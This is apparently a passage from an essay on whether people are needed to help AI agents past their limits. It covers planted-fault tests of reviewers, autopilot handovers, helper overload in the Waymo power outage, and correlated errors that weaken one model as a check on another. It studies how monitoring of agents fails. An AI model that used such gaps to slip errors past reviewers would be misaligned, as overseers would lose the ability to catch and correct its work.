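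Researchers could measure m with less effort by planting known faults in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers missed 2 of 20 faults in the old agent's work and 12 of 20 in the new one's, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.002). The planted faults would have to resemble those each agent really makes, since a crude error in otherwise excellent work might be easier to spot than the agent's own. They would also have to be rare, because if the new agent normally fails on 2% of jobs and researchers put a fault in every second one, reviewers would soon start looking hard again. Planting 20 faults at a rate of 2% takes 1,000 reviewed jobs, which a busy firm could complete within weeks.

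Planted faults are less certain to help reviewers catch real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Researchers can also use planted faults to study why reviewers miss errors, because they can vary how common the faults are separately from how plausible they look. If reviewers of a new agent miss a larger share of faults only because faults have become rare, a company can respond by changing how people check. If the share rises even when faults are as common as before, the errors have become more convincing, and extra vigilance will help less.

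## Who or what can help an agent past its limits

A reviewer who catches a bad billing run has prevented the damage, but the bills still have to go out. The argument's fifth premise is that people must finish such jobs, because a machine at its limit can't get past it alone. If the premise is right, a company that runs agents will always need people who can take over from them; otherwise, it could give the job to another model.

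### The case for people

Bradshaw, Hoffman, Woods and colleagues (2013) argued in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* that no machine is fully autonomous. They wrote that autonomy includes both self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Designers can get the balance between the two wrong in either direction. NASA was so worried about the consequences of a mistake that it had a large team of engineers manage its early Mars rovers in detail, which left some of the rovers' abilities unused. Self-sufficiency also depends on the situation. A household thermostat needs no help indoors, but it wasn't designed for an Antarctic winter.

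Bradshaw and colleagues argued for involving people partly because machines have a limited understanding of the world they act on, whereas people have many ways of reasoning and are good at observing, learning and reading a context. They expected this difference to last for the foreseeable future, and thought that even the most intelligent machines would lack generality. They also noted that skilled people had crucial roles in nearly all of the most challenging deployments up to 2013, including military drones, underwater vehicles and disaster robots. Finally, they argued that only people can answer for the consequences of a machine's actions, and that only people decide how much authority to give it.

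The argument from ability has weakened the most. Language models know something about most subjects, and GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games without instructions. The record shows that people were present in difficult deployments, but not that only people could have done their work. Bradshaw and colleagues also describe an exception in NASA's Remote Agent, which was software for running distant spacecraft. Its designers left people out of the loop because a signal from Earth would have taken too long to arrive in an emergency.

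The argument from responsibility doesn't depend on how capable machines are, so better models don't weaken it. But it supports a narrower conclusion than the premise. A manager can be responsible for the bills while a second model repairs the files, and being responsible doesn't give the manager the skill to repair them. Responsibility does require a person to decide what the agent may do, such as edit the customer table or postpone the run. A person can make some of those decisions in advance.

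The people who help an agent have competence envelopes too. Bradshaw and colleagues write that no person can perform competently in every task and situation. Even a Navy SEAL, who might seem highly autonomous, depends on a team. They argue that people and machines should cover for one another. On this view, a helper can have severe limits, as long as they differ from the agent's. For example, an engineer who knows nothing about tax can still rescue the billing run by phoning the bank.

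### Taking over from automation

Airline pilots have long experience of taking over from machines. According to Woods's summary, Rayo and colleagues' 2025 study of eighteen flights also followed how mismatches between the crew, the automation and the actual situation arose, and how they were resolved or grew worse. Crews played a central part in resolving them, mainly by reconfiguring the automation, which means deciding which automated systems should run, in which mode, and what each should control.

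Taking over from the automation was hard work because crews could not always tell who or what had authority over a function of the aircraft, and the automation sometimes changed its configuration without making this clear. Some systems counteracted or overrode what the crew were trying to do. Others compensated for a fault elsewhere until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was even harder to recover from. The study describes the resulting transfers of control as "bumpy, large, and late".

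A transfer can be all three. Suppose ice builds up on one wing while the autopilot is flying. The autopilot keeps the wings level by applying more and more opposite control, so the crew notice very little. When it has no more control to apply, it disconnects, and the aircraft rolls. The pilots must immediately correct a large imbalance while also finding its cause. If the autopilot had alerted them ten minutes earlier that it was using half of its available control, they could have left the icy air in good time.

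The study is good evidence of how transfers of control go wrong and how crews respond, but much weaker evidence that the help must come from people. The crews did the reconfiguring because nothing else on those aircraft could, and nobody tried an alternative.

Late transfers are also a danger with software agents, partly because an agent's attempts to solve a problem can make its work harder to take over. Suppose the billing run breaks at 2:00 and the bills have to be ready by 6:00. An engineer would need 20 minutes to understand the problem and an hour to repair it, so it seems the agent could wait until 4:40 to ask for help. But suppose the agent tries a new change to the program every 15 minutes, and each one adds 10 minutes to the time the engineer needs to understand the problem. By 3:40 it has made six changes and the engineer needs 2 hours and 20 minutes, so the agent has to ask for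 help by then, an hour earlier than it seemed.

The problem of unclear configurations also applies to agents. A company might have a dozen agents with different permissions, and change their instructions or underlying models from week to week. An engineer called at night has to find out which agents are running and what each may change before stopping one of them. In the aviation study, connections between automated systems could also spread a fault, or make an apparent backup fail along with the main system. An engineer who switches off the billing agent may find that a second agent was using its output to decide which customers to chase for payment.

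Software differs from the cockpit in other ways. It often allows more time for a handover, but the person taking over tends to be less prepared. An engineer can usually pause a program, save a copy of its state and restore last night's version, while an aircraft has to keep flying. But pilots are already at the controls, know that type of aircraft and have practised failures in a simulator, whereas the agent's supervisor may be asleep and may never have read the program the agent was editing. Pausing is also of little use once the work has left the company's computers. For example, a payment that has reached the bank will go through even if the agent is stopped.

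### When every agent asks at once

A skilled, well-prepared helper can still have too little time. Suppose one person supports 100 agents, each of which asks for help once every ten hours on average. The person then gets ten requests an hour. If each takes three minutes, the person is busy half the time and can handle up to 20 requests an hour. If the requests arrive at random, an agent waits only about a minute and a half on average before the person turns to it.

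Now suppose a disturbance affects all the agents at once, such as a change in a service they all use, and requests quadruple to 40 an hour. The person still handles 20, so the backlog grows by 20 an hour. After two hours, 40 agents are waiting, and the last of them will wait another two hours. When requests return to ten an hour, the backlog shrinks by only ten an hour, so it takes another four hours to clear and the delays last six hours in total.

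Hiring in proportion to the number of agents doesn't solve this. With 1,000 agents, ten helpers could handle 200 requests an hour, but a shared disturbance that quadruples the average of 100 would produce 400. In ordinary weeks, if requests were independent, random ups and downs would largely cancel out and the hourly total would typically vary by only about 10. A manager who judged from those weeks might decide that six helpers were plenty.

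Better agents can make the problem worse. Suppose a new model asks for help once every 100 hours instead of every 10, and the company gives each helper 1,000 agents instead of 100. The helper is still busy half of the time. If some change then makes every agent ask once an hour, the helper gets 1,000 requests an hour instead of the 100 they would have had before, and can still handle only 20. This happens if the new model makes fewer ordinary requests but just as many when a surprise affects all the agents at once, and if the company cuts its staff to match the ordinary requests. Both conditions are plausible but not inevitable.

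Woods's standard example of a shared disturbance is the outage at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, on 20 October 2025, which interrupted critical services for many otherwise unrelated organisations. Several more large outages followed within about a month, at AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Cloudflare.

### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many of the city's traffic lights went dark. Waymo had to stop its driverless taxi service there that evening. The case is relevant because Waymo's cars ask people for help when they are unsure, and many of them asked at once. The cars are not language-model agents, and their driving is not evidence of how well a language model would cope.

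A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day during a large power outage. It also reports that requests for confirmation rose sharply and formed a backlog, and that some cars added to the congestion while they waited. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was young, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

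Waymo's Chinmay Jain said at a hearing in March 2026 that the cars got through the early part of the outage without many problems, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The assistants became overloaded as the outage continued into the evening. Just over 800 cars entered the affected area, and Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages among them, so some cars stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve a car at least 63 times. That is about 4% of the stoppages, so most of the stranded cars needed an answer from an assistant or a clear road rather than someone to drive them away.

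The overload spread to other helpers. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Firefighters and police moved some of the cars themselves, which took them away from their own work. According to SFCTA, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of crews at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. We would expect this from the theory of graceful extensibility, since a unit that runs out of room can also use up its neighbours' room.

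Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) within days of the outage that it did not look like a failure of the cars' software, and called it an "operational management failure". This seems right about what went wrong first, but the software and the staffing have to be judged together. Having a car request help at every small doubt is sensible if an answer comes in seconds, but if 800 cars do this on the same evening, each request lengthens the wait for all the others. In the earlier example, with 40 agents waiting, one more three-minute request at the front of the queue adds two hours to their combined waiting time. An agent that weighs the loss from failure against the burden of asking should therefore include the delay to others, and it needs access to the queue length to do so.

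The order in which helpers answer requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some of the cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so assistants might have had to free particular cars first. He suspected that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone, though he said he was speculating. Software agents can block one another similarly, for example when one holds a lock on a database that ten others need.

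It is unclear how much spare capacity Waymo had. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published two months after the outage, reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They answer questions from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and a car's software may reject their advice. We can't calculate how close the assistants normally are to saturation without knowing how often the cars request help. A US senator questioned seven driverless-vehicle companies, including Waymo, about remote assistance and said that none of their answers disclosed this figure, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without it, outsiders also can't tell how much of the cars' everyday success depends on people.

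Some of Waymo's remedies add people or make better use of them, such as more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. Participants at the hearing also discussed whether meal-delivery workers from companies such as DoorDash could help stranded cars. Another remedy replaces human help with software. Jain said at the hearing that Waymo can now message the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights, as ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports. One message can replace thousands of requests, which is a strong counterexample to the idea that each extension of a machine needs a person's attention. But people had to recognise the problem and build the remedy, and it covers a kind of event that had already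 happened.

Flooding stopped the service again eleven months later. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that after heavy rain in November 2026, several cars blocked junctions, apparently because they would not drive through flooded streets. Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May, after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and had updated their software. The report does not suggest that the assistants were overloaded this time. In both cases, people at Waymo dealt with the cars' limit by taking them off the streets, which protected the public but left passengers without a ride.

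### Asking another model

Software helpers don't saturate the way people do. If 1,000 agents need help in the same hour, a company can start more copies of a helper model within minutes, as long as it can get the computing power. The helper is available day and night and can process a long log in seconds. These large advantages explain why a company might prefer a second model to a night shift of engineers.

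The disadvantage is that the helper may fail in the same places as the agent. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault 1% of the time. In general, if each misses a share q and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

q² + r × q × (1 − q)

With q at 10% and r at 0.5, there is a 5.5% chance that both checkers miss the same fault. Once the first has missed a fault, the second misses it 55% of the time instead of 10%. Two copies that always make the same mistakes have a correlation of 1, so the second adds nothing.

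*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers in two public collections of test results and found that different models often make the same mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average in one collection and 60% in the other, about twice what the study's baselines predicted or more. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. One of Google's models and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, so as models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second model is less likely to catch those that remain.

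Newer models appear to have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including most of those the vote got wrong.

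Voting is a poor use of a second model, however, and its disagreement with the first is more useful as a warning. Suppose two models do the same job separately, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, so that both are wrong on 5.5% of jobs. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, 3.3% of all jobs go wrong without any disagreement, compared with 10% for one model. Even a strongly correlated second model removes two thirds of these silent errors. But the models disagree on 11.2% of jobs, and each disagreement has to be settled. If a person has to do that, saturation is a problem again.

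*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a way to measure this kind of shared failure. It divides the number of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong, which gives about 23% in the example. It then compares this share with the share expected from the two models' error rates and from other models' behaviour on the same questions. The comparison matters because a question with one very tempting wrong answer will mislead unrelated models too. The measure could help a company choose a pair of models that share fewer mistakes than most.

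*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked at forecasts instead of test questions. Across 568 predictions by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, the errors of each pair had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If three forecasters are equally good, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by about 15% at a correlation of 0.77, and by about 53% at 0.2. Part of the correlation arises because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The comparison with humans is also rough because the human figures come from other research, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

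All of these studies gave models the same question and the same information. Another model may help much more if it has something the agent lacks. For example, a helper that can open the bank's new file specification will probably solve the format problem even if it shares all of the agent's habits. Ordinary software, such as a program that compares an agent's claims with its log, can also fail for different reasons than a model does. People can too, but only if they form their own view. The experiment with nurses suggests that showing people the agent's answer first can remove much of the independence that makes them useful.

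A helper should also run on different infrastructure from the agent. If both depend on the same cloud service, one outage will stop both, even if they reason differently.

Other models and ordinary software can therefore supply much of the help that the fifth premise assigns to people. The premise holds best when the agent needs authority that nobody has delegated or a favour from another organisation, or when all the available models misread the situation in the same way. These cases may be a small share of requests, but they are likely to come with the least warning.

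### Designing for help

In his slides, Woods argues that designers should plan for people and several software agents to work together when events disrupt them. He lists five directions for this work, which are at quite different stages.

1. *Studying automation's part in incidents.* Investigators trace what each automated system did as an incident developed, and whether it helped or hindered. The study of eighteen flights shows that this can be done, at least in aviation.
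2. *Managing the configuration.* People and machines would adjust together which agents are active, and what each may do, at the pace of events. This is a proposal. Woods says that the work now falls heavily on people, who get minimal support.
3. *What's Next diagrams.* These displays would show what each agent in a group is going to do next, given everything else that is happening. Woods has custom examples and an online demonstration, but no tools that work for large systems.
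4. *Capacity for manoeuvre.* Each agent would track how much room it has left and adapt before it is saturated. Woods cites mathematical and realistic demonstrations for flight automation and for networks of digital services.
5. *Testing joint activity.* Researchers disrupt work that is already under way and measure how well people and machines coordinate, and whether they can resume. Computer models and design guidelines exist.

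None of the demonstrations he lists involves language-model agents, but some of the ideas would be easy to try with them. Many agents already write a plan before they act, so even a crude What's Next display could be useful to an engineer. If the display showed that the billing agent was about to send 400 files and that another agent was about to restart the database, the engineer could delay one of them. But an agent may abandon its plan after the next tool result, so the display would need constant updating, and the plan would be least reliable when the agent met a surprise.

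Capacity for manoeuvre is useful to helpers as well as agents. In the earlier example of the person with 100 agents, the backlog grows by 20 requests an hour after requests quadruple. The company could pause half of the agents when ten requests are waiting, which would happen after 30 minutes. The remaining 50 agents make about 20 requests an hour, which is as many as the person can handle, so the queue stays near ten instead of reaching 40. The company temporarily loses the paused agents' work, but the others get answers in about 30 minutes. Software could do the pausing if somebody had decided beforehand which agents could safely stop.

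A company can also rehearse for a flood of requests for help. On a quiet afternoon, it could have all of its agents send a harmless question within the same few minutes, then see how long the answers take and which agents do damage while they wait. This test depends less than most tests of surprise on someone imagining the surprise first, because a flood of requests puts much the same load on the helpers whether the cause is a power cut, a bank's new file format, or something nobody has thought of.
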